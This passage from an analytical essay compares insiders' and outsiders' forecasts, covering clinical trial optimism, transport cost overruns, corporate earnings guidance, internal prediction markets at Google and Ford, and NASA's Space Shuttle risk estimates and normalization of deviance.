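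| Score for always stating the base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Discrimination | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The base rates were 48.3% for a favourable result, 54.0% for full recruitment and 27.3% for finishing on time. The last row shows discrimination, which is the chance that the investigator on a randomly chosen successful trial gave a higher probability than the investigator on a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

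The investigators were too optimistic about all three events, and on recruitment and timing they would have scored better by answering 50% every time, which requires no data. The comparison with base rates is a little unfair to them, because the researchers calculated the recruitment and timing rates from trials registered in the same years, so no investigator could have looked them up in advance.

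Benjamin and colleagues also measured how much poor calibration added to each Brier score: 0.064 for the main result, 0.150 for recruitment and 0.406 for timing. Subtracting these amounts shows roughly how the investigators would have scored if they had been just as well informed but not optimistic. On the main result they would have scored about 0.19, clearly better than the 0.25 of someone who knew only how often these trials succeeded. On timing they would have scored about 0.11, while someone who gave every trial a 13.4% chance would have scored 0.12. So the investigators knew something useful about their main results, but almost nothing about which trials would finish on time. (A correction worked out from the same trials looks slightly better than it would on new ones.)

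The raw answers show the same difference. Trials that investigators thought more likely than not to succeed on the main result did so in 56% of cases, compared with 43% for all trials. Trials they thought more likely than not to close on time did so in 14% of cases, compared with 13% for all trials.

The survey can't show why, but one likely reason is that investigators choose their own completion dates. An investigator who expects slow recruitment can register a date four years away instead of two. The date already reflects what she knows, so whether she meets it depends on what she didn't foresee. But she doesn't choose the threshold for statistical significance, so her knowledge of earlier studies of the drug still helps her forecast the main result. If this is right, investigators may be able to predict which trials will be slow even though they can't predict which will be late. The same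 would apply to a company forecasting whether it will meet its own schedule.

Investigators have more influence over recruitment and timing than over whether a drug works, yet their forecasts of recruitment and timing were the ones that proved far too optimistic. Perhaps feeling in control makes forecasters more optimistic than their actual control justifies.

The investigators' forecasts may not have matched their actual beliefs. Nobody paid them for accuracy, and Benjamin and colleagues suspect that some wanted to project confidence. Nearly all the answers were multiples of five, which may mean they answered quickly. The 104 trials with a known main result tended to be larger and at a later stage than other trials, so the discrimination of 0.76 may not hold for trials in general.

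Of the survey's four questions, the only one about harm was how likely serious side effects were to exceed a set level. This is the closest of the four to forecasting an accident, but the researchers did not publish the results because trials report side effects too inconsistently. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether investigators underestimate the danger to their patients.

### Experts forecasting other people's trials

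The same research group has also asked experts to forecast the outcomes of other people's trials. According to early results summarized in McGill University's *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?* (2018), these forecasts were not very accurate and "if anything were too pessimistic". In The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, Jonathan Kimmelman, who runs the group, says that oncologists in one study did worse than if they had always answered 50%. He adds that they might have done better with stronger incentives for accuracy.

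*The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) found more skill. In the study, 148 cancer experts made 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials. Half of the experts first practised on five completed trials with feedback, which made no significant difference. The two groups had Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.22, better than the 0.25 they would have got by always forecasting 50%, and discrimination of 0.73 and 0.70.

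These experts were about as good as the principal investigators at telling successes from failures. They were much better calibrated, since poor calibration added only 0.01 to their scores, compared with 0.064 for the investigators. This is consistent with the idea that running a trial makes people more optimistic without giving them much more information about its result. But the two groups forecast different trials, so the difference in calibration could be due to the trials rather than the forecasters. All 25 of the experts' trials were about breast cancer, leukaemia or lymphoma, while only 12 of the investigators' 104 were about any kind of cancer.

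A smaller study, *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020), did compare insiders' and outsiders' forecasts of the same trials. In it, 71 neurology experts forecast the results of three trials that were within six months of closing, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Some were co-investigators on the trials and others were independent. The two groups were about equally accurate, and according to Benjamin and colleagues, the co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments. Only 18% of all the experts did better than a forecast that favoured no particular outcome.

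Three trials are too few to settle whether insiders forecast worse than outsiders, and a co-investigator usually has less at stake than the person in charge. Still, this is the fairest of the comparisons, and the insiders in it showed neither the extra optimism nor the extra knowledge one might expect.

Outsiders can be very optimistic too. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) asked researchers whether independent laboratories could repeat published cancer experiments on mice. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats with results did. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.55, about as bad as the principal investigators' score on timing.

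None of these forecasters was responsible for the repeats, but many worked in the same field. Those whose own research was closest to an experiment scored 0.61 on it, while those from further away scored 0.52, though this difference could be due to chance. People who run trials may therefore be optimistic partly because they believe in their field, and an outside expert from the same field would share that optimism. This is a reason for our chemical company to ask an insurer, and not only another chemical engineer, for a second opinion.

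### What a planning document reveals

Before a clinical trial starts, investigators forecast how large the treatment's effect will be, because this determines how many patients they need. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2011), in *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, examined 359 cancer trials and found that 17% had effects that matched what the investigators expected. *‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials* covers 130 trials published between 2007 and 2017, of which 9.8% had an effect at least as large as projected. If the projections had been unbiased, about half of the trials should have.

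But the investigators may not have believed these numbers. Halving the expected effect quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose an investigator expects an effect that would take 800 patients to detect, but can recruit only 200. If she writes down an effect twice as large, a trial of 200 will look big enough. Benjamin and colleagues raise this possibility in their survey paper, and point out that an inflated effect might even reflect a realistic view of how few patients will join.

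Their survey asked investigators directly for probabilities and gave them no obvious reward for a high answer. A planning document, by contrast, has to persuade a funder or an ethics committee, so it is hard to tell whether an overly optimistic forecast in it reflects optimism bias or strategic misreporting. Researchers have argued over this question about large construction projects for more than twenty years.

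### Construction costs

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, adjusted for inflation, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. They found that 86% of the projects cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail projects overran by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%. They found no sign that estimates had improved in 70 years.

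One of their examples is the Channel Tunnel between England and France. In 1987, the company that owned it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast.

These figures are strong evidence that estimates are too low on average, but they don't show that outsiders would have estimated better, because the study included no outside estimates of the same projects.

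Flyvbjerg and colleagues considered two main explanations for the bias, sincere optimism and strategic lying. They gave three main arguments that lying explained the data best, though they did not claim final proof.

The first is that honest mistakes should go in both directions, so overestimates should be about as common as underestimates. This rules out random error but not sincere optimism, which also pushes every estimate the same way. Overruns can also have another innocent cause, because a project can cost three times the estimate but can't cost less than nothing. A planner who honestly states the single most likely cost will therefore be too low on average. This can't explain all the overruns, though. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, a standard lopsided curve, an average overrun of 28% would go with overruns in about two-thirds of projects, but 86% actually overran.

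The second argument is that a whole profession would not stay optimistic for 70 years without learning from its mistakes. Buehler's experiments give reason to doubt this, because the students in them stayed optimistic despite knowing their own record. The study also had decision dates for only 111 projects, and overruns varied so much that it could easily have missed an improvement of 10 percentage points between the earlier and later halves.

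The third argument is the most direct, because it relies on planners' own admissions. The transport scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners involved in American transit projects. Many told him they had "cooked" forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the estimated cost and raised the expected number of passengers for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the forecasts proved wrong, the politician blamed the staff. But Wachs's sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

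### The dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui

In 2018, two construction researchers, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, attacked this work as "akin to being fake news". They objected to the sample and to measuring overruns from the decision to build. They also called the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy, and attributed much of the overrun to changes in project scope. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied at length in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. All fourteen had worked on research that used the disputed data, theory or methods.

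The critics would measure overruns from when the contract is signed, which usually makes the overruns smaller because it comes later. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that this is the right way to judge a contractor, but that people who approve a project need to know whether the estimate in front of them is accurate. Their starting point is better for judging forecasts. They agree that the sample was probably not representative, but argue that true overruns are likely to be larger than those in the sample, because managers of the worst projects have a reason to withhold their data. They also point out that 55 of 58 Australian projects in one of Love's own studies overran, even when measured from the contract.

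Other data give lower figures. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found cost overruns in 65% of the 51 projects it researched itself and in 34% of 542 projects from a consultancy's database. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject the second figure, partly because the institute removed 56 projects with especially large overruns and assumed no early overrun where early cost data were missing. Both are good reasons to think 34% is too low. It seems well established that large transport projects usually overrun, but how often depends on which projects one counts and the date from which one measures overruns.

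The argument about causes is harder to settle. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light rail project, gained safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences after its original design. The critics would call this a change of scope. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that such changes are so common that a good estimate would allow for them. That seems right as a standard for forecasts, but it doesn't show what the planners were thinking. The overrun would be the same whether they left the safer crossings out to keep the price down, failed to think of them, or estimated the original design correctly before the city decided to buy something better.

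According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wrote that no evidence supports delusion and deception "as the main explanations" for low estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote the sentence without those four words and answer it with Wachs's interviews and later ones of their own, in which a planner says of such projects, "You know that the budget is too low". The interviews are good evidence that some planners deceive, which refutes the shortened claim but not the full one, because admissions can't show how much of the average overrun came from planners who knew their estimates were too low.

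The two sides have since moved somewhat closer. The 2002 study rejected optimism as a primary cause, but the 2018 reply calls delusion and deception complementary. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, still argued that the data behind the planning-fallacy explanation don't stand up to scrutiny. Love later co-authored *Bias versus error* (Ika, Pinto and colleagues, 2022), which discusses both error and bias as reasons why projects fall short.

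### Telling optimism from lying

The remedy depends on the cause. An honest planner can use reference class forecasting, which adjusts an estimate based on how similar projects turned out, but deterring a dishonest one may require penalties.

The size of the bias is weak evidence about its cause. Principal investigators gave their trials a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did. No funding depended on their answers, so sincere optimism, perhaps with some bravado, can evidently produce a very large bias.

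Flyvbjerg predicts in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) that bias comes mainly from optimism in small projects and from misrepresentation in big and politically important ones. If so, bias should grow with political pressure. The 2002 study suggested a similar test, comparing projects that compete for money with projects that get it by formula. American highways mostly get their money by formula, and roads did have smaller overruns than rail.

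But competition can cause overruns even when everybody is honest. Suppose ten cities each plan a tunnel that will really cost $100 million. Their engineers make honest estimates, which scatter around the true cost with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the government funds the tunnel with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten such estimates will be about $69 million on average, so the winning tunnel will overrun by about 45%. Real governments don't choose projects on estimated cost alone, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. It would still make projects that compete for money overrun more than others, and we would expect the same pattern if planners lied to win funding.

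A better test would be to ask planners for a second, confidential cost estimate at the time of approval and pay them if it proved accurate. Confidential estimates well above the public ones would point to misreporting. Choosing the cheapest project couldn't explain the gap, because the same person would have made both estimates on the same day.

For projects already built, the closest substitute is internal documents. An internal estimate well above the published one would be strong evidence of deception, and lawsuits over misleading transport forecasts in Australia and the United States could uncover some such estimates. But people mostly sue over the worst forecasts, so even many such cases would not show how common lying is among ordinary projects.

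## Companies: managers and employees against outside forecasters

Many managers of companies listed on a stock market publish a forecast of annual earnings, and analysts at banks and brokers forecast the same figure. This allows the comparison that was missing for construction projects, between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts of the same outcome. The task is equally hard for both groups, and their forecasts can later be checked against the company's accounts.

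### Who forecasts earnings better

*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share. It found that which group forecast more accurately depended on what was driving the company's earnings.

Analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes moved with economy-wide factors such as GDP or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders could hardly anticipate, which was the case when a company had unusually large inventories, had spare capacity or was making a loss.

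Suppose our chemical company has a warehouse full of unsold solvent. It can sell the solvent cheaply, write down its value or wait for a better price, and each choice leads to a different profit. The finance director knows which one the board prefers, while an analyst has to guess. But if this year's profit depends mainly on the price of natural gas, knowing the board's preference helps little. The analyst may know more about gas prices, perhaps because they follow a dozen companies that buy gas and have a colleague who forecasts its price.

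Hutton and colleagues found that managers and analysts forecast about equally well for companies whose results follow those of their competitors. Analysts usually specialize in an industry, which might help them with these companies, but managers may watch their competitors just as closely.

Analysts can be better than managers at judging the economy without being especially good at it. *Machine Learning Panel Data Regressions with Heavy-tailed Dependent Data* (2020) describes two earlier studies suggesting that analysts also concentrate on the company and its industry and don't take full account of economic events.

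This comparison is fairer than most, but managers can still postpone maintenance or an advertising campaign until next year if earnings look likely to fall short of their forecast. Some of their advantage at companies where their decisions matter may come from this rather than better judgment.

If the same division of knowledge held for accidents, the chemical company's staff would be the best judges of whether their own valves will fail, and an outsider might better judge the chance that a regional power cut will stop the cooling pumps. But analysts can follow a company's sales and prices all year, while few outsiders can monitor its safety systems as closely. Insiders may therefore have a larger knowledge advantage over outsiders for accidents than for earnings, though they also have fewer past accidents to learn from.

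### How firms react to news

Managers may do worse at forecasting the economy because they pay too little attention to it. Born, Enders and colleagues (summarized in VoxEU's *Island illusion*) tested this with more than 15 years of data from a monthly survey of about 1,500 firms by the German research institute ifo. The firms' answers include a forecast of how their own production will change over the next three months.

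The test relies on the principle that if forecasters make full use of what they know, nothing they knew at the time should predict their errors. Born and colleagues therefore estimated a relationship of this form:

actual change − forecast change = a + b × (news about the firm) + c × (news about the economy) + chance

They measured news about the firm as the firm-specific part of the revision in its production forecast. They measured news about the economy as the gap between the latest ifo index, a widely watched indicator of German business conditions, and what forecasters polled by Bloomberg had expected. Firms could know both when they made their forecasts, so b and c should both be zero.

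Suppose the chemical company expects production to grow by 2%, wins a contract and raises its forecast to 8%. Production then grows by 5%, so the error is −3 points. One miss means little, but if production usually falls short after the company raises its forecast, and usually beats the forecast after the company lowers it, b is negative. The company's forecasts would then be more accurate if it revised them by less.

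Born and colleagues found that b was negative, so firms overreacted to news about themselves. They also found that c was positive, so firms underreacted to news about the economy. After a good surprise about the economy, production tended to grow by more than firms expected. An Italian survey gave the same main results.

Firms of every size and age commonly overreacted to their own news. Reactions to news about the economy varied more, but most firms underreacted, and larger firms underreacted more. Both errors grew during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009.

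Some of the apparent overreaction may come from careless answers. If a manager mistakenly enters a forecast 3 points too high, the revision rises by 3 points and the measured error falls by 3. Random mistakes alone would therefore make b negative. They can't explain the underreaction to the economy, because one firm's mistake has almost no effect on the national index.

Born and colleagues explain both results with a model of "island illusion", in which firms underestimate how much the overall economy affects them. Events at the firm attract managers' attention automatically and so get too much weight in their forecasts. A single number in the model sets the strength of the illusion and determines both the overreaction and the underreaction. For example, suppose the economy grows 4 points more than expected, and this adds 2 points to the chemical company's production. Managers who think the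 economy matters only half as much as it does will raise their forecast by 1 point.

This is another example of the inside view, but it doesn't always lead to optimism. A firm that overreacts is too optimistic after good news about itself and too pessimistic after bad news. This overreaction makes it less likely that firms ignore bad news about their own production, but the regression combines good and bad news, so firms could still react more strongly to one than to the other.

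Firms that overreacted more to their own news had lower profits, and both kinds of error were more common among firms with volatile production. The errors may have led to poor decisions, or volatile firms may be harder to forecast. General competence may matter too, since *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) found that better-managed British firms forecast both their own sales and GDP more accurately.

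### What managers know despite their errors

Listed companies often publish "guidance" on their future earnings. *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance* (Call, Hribar and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 357 managers about it and interviewed nine in depth. According to Bloomberg's *Company Earnings Guidance Is Wrong About 70% of the Time*, more than three-quarters of those surveyed thought their company's earnings were very likely to fall within its guidance. The study found that guidance was accurate only about 30% of the time.

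Call and colleagues conclude that managers are miscalibrated about the accuracy of their guidance. The managers are not necessarily too optimistic, because earnings can also come in above the guidance. Some companies may guide low on purpose so that they can later report better earnings than expected, and managing analysts' expectations was one of the most common reasons managers gave for publishing guidance. But managers who guided low on purpose would have little reason to expect earnings within the guidance, so they would not have told the researchers they did unless they were repeating their company's public position. The survey is therefore better evidence that managers overestimate their precision than that they are too optimistic or dishonest.

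Bloomberg reports that inaccurate company guidance also influences outside analysts' estimates, so the analysts repeat some of the insiders' errors. Someone who wants an independent opinion of a company's risks would do better to ask an outsider who hasn't yet seen the company's own figure.

Investors can correct for a consistent bias once they know about it. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2013) argue that managers' consistently biased forecasts can therefore be more informative than forecasts that are right on average but erratic.

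Some forecasts are wrong mainly about timing. Michael Kimbrough, Hanna Lee and Yue Zheng examined 14,449 annual forecasts that managers made from 1995 to 2016. According to Maryland Smith, Kimbrough's business school, a significant part of the errors predicted later earnings. For example, a drug company might expect regulators to approve a new product this year. If the approval comes a year late, this year's forecast is wrong, but the managers still knew something about the company's future. An outsider who dismissed the forecast after the first year would miss that information.

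Top managers also lack information that their employees have. *The Information Asymmetry between Management* reports that management forecasts tended to be too pessimistic when employees' outlook was more positive and too optimistic when it was more negative. A one-standard-deviation difference in employees' outlook was associated with a difference in management's error equal to 51% of the sample average.

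The paper takes this as evidence that top managers lack some of the information their employees have. Alternatively, managers may deliberately forecast low in good times, when employees are cheerful. But unless managers also hide bad news, that seems less able to explain why they are too optimistic when employees are gloomy. Either way, a company's official forecast can leave out things that people inside the company know, and prediction markets are one way to bring them out.

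### Betting inside companies

In a prediction market, people trade securities that pay out if an event happens. If a security pays one unit when a product launches on time, a price of 0.46 implies a 46% chance of an on-time launch. Anyone who thinks that figure is too high can profit by selling, whatever their rank.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets among employees at Google, Ford and an anonymous basic materials producer they call Firm X. The markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower squared error than those of the companies' own experts.

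The working paper *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compares prediction markets with expert forecasts at three companies. At Ford, the market's squared error in forecasting weekly sales of six models was 26% lower than an expert's, although with only 78 forecasts this could be due to chance. The market's squared error was also 27% lower at Google, on questions such as how many people would use Gmail, and 8% to 9% lower at Firm X, on economic indicators.

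At Google, the expert was usually the product's manager, who divided the possible outcomes into five ranges that seemed equally likely. The middle of the third range was used as the manager's forecast. So the person closest to the product forecast less accurately than a crowd of colleagues. But the colleagues could see the ranges before they traded, so they could start from the manager's forecast and improve on it. The manager may also have put little effort into choosing the ranges.

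The Ford comparison avoids both problems, because sales forecasting mattered a great deal to the company and hardly any traders could see the official forecast. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz used both forecasts together to predict sales, the market forecast had a weight of 0.67 and the expert forecast 0.38. The expert forecast evidently contained information that the market forecast lacked, and a mixture of the two would have been the best forecast.

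All these forecasters were insiders, so the markets can't show whether outsiders would have done better. Some of the markets' success probably comes from averaging forecasts, which cancels out individual errors but not any optimism the employees shared.

#### Optimism at Google

Google ran 270 markets between April 2005 and September 2007, and 1,465 people traded in them. In an earlier study of these markets, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that securities tied to outcomes that were good for Google cost about 10 percentage points too much. In markets with only two possible outcomes, the better one traded at 46% on average, but that was 26 points too high, which means that it happened only about 20% of the time. (These averages count every trade, so heavily traded questions matter more.)

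The 2013 paper separates the bias by topic, after allowing for other pricing errors.

| Topic | Markets | Price of the best outcome for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 38 | 24 points too high |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points too high (could be chance) |
| Demand for products | 51 | 4 points too high (could be chance) |
| External news | 42 | 11 points too low |

This evidence is unusually direct because the same workforce forecast both kinds of event in the same system for the same prizes. The employees were far too optimistic about Google's own deadlines and too pessimistic about external news. But the table measures bias rather than overall accuracy, so it doesn't prove that they forecast external news better.

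Google's employees were most optimistic about events that the company's staff could influence, as the leaders of clinical trials had been about recruitment and timing. Wishful thinking alone doesn't explain this, because the external news in the table also mattered to Google, and employees didn't overprice good external news.

Bad luck probably doesn't explain the optimism. An unexpectedly disappointing few years at Google would have made reasonable forecasts look too hopeful, but its share price more than tripled during the period.

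At least some of the employees' optimism seems to have been sincere. They may have bet on their projects to impress management, since the company displayed the prices on its internal home page and the prizes for good forecasting were small, at about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. But one day's rise in the share price should hardly change anyone's wish to impress their boss, and the bias did change with the share price. After a day on which Google's stock rose by 2%, good outcomes traded about 3 to 4 points higher than usual, and the effect disappeared a day later.

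New employees at Google made more optimistic trades than longer-serving ones, especially on deadlines and demand. Most of the new employees had come straight from university. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that newcomers may have mistaken these goals for forecasts.

People who worked on the project in question and their friends made about 10% of the trades. Both groups tended to bet on good outcomes, although the tendency among project staff could be due to chance. Neither group did measurably better or worse than other traders, so any useful private information the project staff had didn't earn them a detectable profit.

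Programmers earned about 9 points more per trade than other employees. They knew this kind of work, but most had no part in the particular project. A company that wants to know whether a project is in trouble may get a better answer from an engineer on another team than from the project's manager or an outside consultant.

#### How the bias disappeared

Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that good outcomes at Google were overpriced by about 21 points at the start and that this optimistic bias had essentially disappeared by the end.

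Traders with good past results tended to bet against optimistic outcomes and were more likely to keep trading. Only 36% of traders took part again in the following quarter, so the market improved partly because weaker forecasters left. Experienced traders also corrected some other pricing errors, such as overpriced favourites. But in the 2013 analysis, trading experience on its own had little effect on how optimistic people's bets were, whereas in the 2008 paper, experienced traders profited from the optimism.

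This result is more encouraging than that of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, in which students remained optimistic despite knowing their own record. But Google's traders learned the outcomes of 25 or 30 questions every quarter, and the bad forecasters could stop trading. Staff at a plant that has never exploded get no such feedback, and a manager who underestimates the danger may stay in the job for years.

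The other two companies provide weaker evidence about optimism. Ford also ran markets on whether focus groups would like possible new features, such as a vacuum cleaner inside the car. The prices were much too high, and features with only mixed support among employees seem never to have reached the required level of interest. The 2013 paper called this optimism, but employees who were optimistic in these markets always had to buy, so they may have preferred buying to selling. The abstract of the 2015 version mentions an optimism bias only at Google.

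At Firm X, 57 hand-picked employees traded almost entirely on external events, such as unemployment and commodity prices, and showed hardly any consistent bias. This fits the contrast at Google between forecasts of deadlines and forecasts of external news. But the two companies chose their traders differently, so the topic may not be the only reason their results differed.

#### When management dislikes the forecast

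In one of Google's markets, traders gave the company very poor odds of hiring a senior executive, which it had failed to do for six quarters in a row. A Google executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then announced changes to the plan. Google made the hire that quarter. Anyone who bet against it that quarter because of the earlier failures would have lost, although the traders' earlier pessimism may have helped to solve the problem.

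By contrast, Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases, at different companies, in which senior management shut down or limited an internal market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a "high-profile debacle". Four anecdotes don't show how often this happens, and management may already have known about the problems or feared that the forecasts would count as inside information. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price. Still, if companies are more likely to close markets that forecast trouble, the surviving records will contain too few warnings.

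### Employees and their employer's stock

Earnings, sales and launch dates measure how well a company performs, but they reveal little about how likely its staff think a catastrophe is. Banks' internal risk models are at least designed to estimate severe losses. Employees' opinions of their employer's stock come closer to measuring perceived danger, because the stock can become worthless if the company fails.

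Many American workers can hold their employer's stock in a 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. In 2001, the economist Shlomo Benartzi, the insurer John Hancock and the fund manager Vanguard reported evidence that workers rated their employer's stock as less risky than a fund that holds many companies' stocks. But workers rated other companies' stocks as riskier than such a fund.

The workers were right about the other companies. A fund spreads its money across many companies, so one company's collapse does limited damage, while someone who owns only that company's stock can lose everything. The workers seem to have understood this in general but not applied it to their own employer.

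This evidence avoids a problem with many studies of unrealistic optimism, in which most people can truthfully say that their risk is below average. Almost any single stock is riskier than a broad fund, so most workers who say their employer's stock is safer are wrong. The limits of a rating scale also can't explain why workers treated their employer's stock differently from other stocks.

Employees know more about their own company, which could reasonably make them less uncertain about it. Benartzi looked at how employees invested their savings, which gives some indication of how much they knew. They put more into company stock after it had done well, but the amounts they chose did not predict how it would do next, so these choices showed no sign of private knowledge about the company's prospects.

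People also tend to be overconfident about companies they know well, whether or not they work for them. To separate familiarity from loyalty, researchers could ask the chemical company's staff about its main supplier, which they deal with every day but feel no particular loyalty to. If the staff rated the supplier's stock as safe too, familiarity would be the better explanation.

In an April 2002 telephone survey reported by PLANSPONSOR, a publication about retirement plans, a third of participants thought their company's stock was no riskier than a government bond fund. More than half had invested in the stock because they believed it was low-risk. The energy company Enron had gone bankrupt four months earlier, and many of its employees had lost retirement savings held in its stock, but only 25% of those surveyed said the Enron case had made them less comfortable about their own company's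 stock.

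## How organizations have estimated their own hazards

Few organizations have estimated the probability that their own work would end in disaster. NASA, the US space agency, did so for the Space Shuttle, and then flew it often enough for others to check the estimate. This case is detailed, but it is only one, and people studied it because it went wrong. Experiments on near misses can test one suspected cause at a time, and data on bank loans can show how often estimates fail, because thousands of borrowers default. All of this evidence concerns hazard neglect, an organization's failure to notice, believe or act on signs of danger in its own work.

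### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

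The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been

1 − 0.99999¹³⁵ − 135 × 0.00001 × 0.99999¹³⁴ ≈ 0.0000009

or about one in a million. At 1 in 100, the same calculation gives 39%. Suppose someone had started out 99.9% sure of management's figure and had given the engineers' figure the remaining 0.1%. By the last flight, that person should have been more than 99% sure of the engineers' figure.

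But nobody had this record in 1985. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would happen 79% of the time, so they were hardly any evidence against the engineers' estimate. To judge between the two figures before the accident, managers had to look at other rockets and at the condition of their own.

The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. An audit published by the National Academies also used 1 in 50 per booster, or 1 in 25 for the shuttle's two boosters together. One of the 50 boosters on the first 25 shuttle flights failed. NASA then redesigned them, and none of the next 220 failed. A single failure can't establish a rate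 of 1 in 50, but if management's figure had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle in 25 flights would have been only 1 in 4,000.

NASA officials rejected the comparison because the other rockets had carried no people. In a 1985 safety analysis, they wrote that with a crew on board, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that crewed programs relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, management's number was so far from the engineers' judgment.

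The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines, which are separate from the boosters, would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
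| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The outsider's estimate was the highest but probably not the most accurate. The main engines never caused a mission to fail in 135 flights. The chance of such a record would be 7% if the risk per flight were 2 in 100, 26% if it were 1 in 100, and 64% if it were 1 in 300. NASA also improved the engines over the years, so the record can't show who was right in 1986. But the estimate from the engineers at Marshall, who were insiders, fits the record at least as well as the outsider's.

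### How warnings became reassurance

Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. On several flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had leaked past the rings or eroded them, though the design allowed for neither. In one case, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials said there was a safety factor of three.

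Feynman compared NASA's claim that the shuttle's O-rings had a safety factor of three to making the same claim about a cracked bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was designed to carry, the design has failed, and nobody knows how deep the next crack will be. NASA predicted O-ring erosion with a formula, but the formula was a curve fitted to data, and some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high.

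He found the same gradual loosening in the rules for the main engines. NASA originally certified an engine for half the time that two sample engines had run without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, when inspectors had found the earliest crack. That crack could have formed at any time since the previous inspection at 1,100 seconds. NASA came to count a blade as failed only if it broke completely, although aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure. By NASA's definition, no engine had ever failed.

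The sociologist Barry Turner drew on British accident inquiries in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) to describe how such dangers build up during what he called an incubation period. An organization starts with beliefs about what is dangerous and rules that match them. Then things happen that don't fit those beliefs. Staff miss some of them and explain others away, and different people hold pieces of information that nobody puts together. Staff may also dismiss complaints from outsiders because they assume outsiders understand less. Residents of the Welsh village of Aberfan had complained for years about a heap of coal waste before it slid onto a school in 1966, killing 144 people.

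Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the shuttle itself in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how engineers and managers came to accept damage to the rings. They found damage that the design did not predict, studied it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. After that, they compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of the original design. Vaughan argued that engineers as well as managers took part in this, and that most of them were following NASA's procedures, not knowingly breaking its rules. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters did recommend waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them.

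### The trouble with studying only disasters

Turner and Vaughan both worked backwards from disasters, so loosened rules may look like a stronger warning than they are, just as worrying memos do after an accident. Suppose that 1% of chemical plants have an accident, that 80% of those plants had loosened a safety rule, and that 50% of all plants have done so. Investigators would find loosened rules at most of the plants that had accidents, but a plant that had loosened its rules would have only a 1.6% chance of an accident, compared with 0.4% for a plant that hadn't. That fourfold difference would still be worth acting on.

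The engineers who argued about the rings made a similar mistake. They looked mainly at the flights with damaged rings, which had launched in both warm and cool weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. Nearly all the flights without damage had launched in warm weather. All four of the coolest launches had damaged rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

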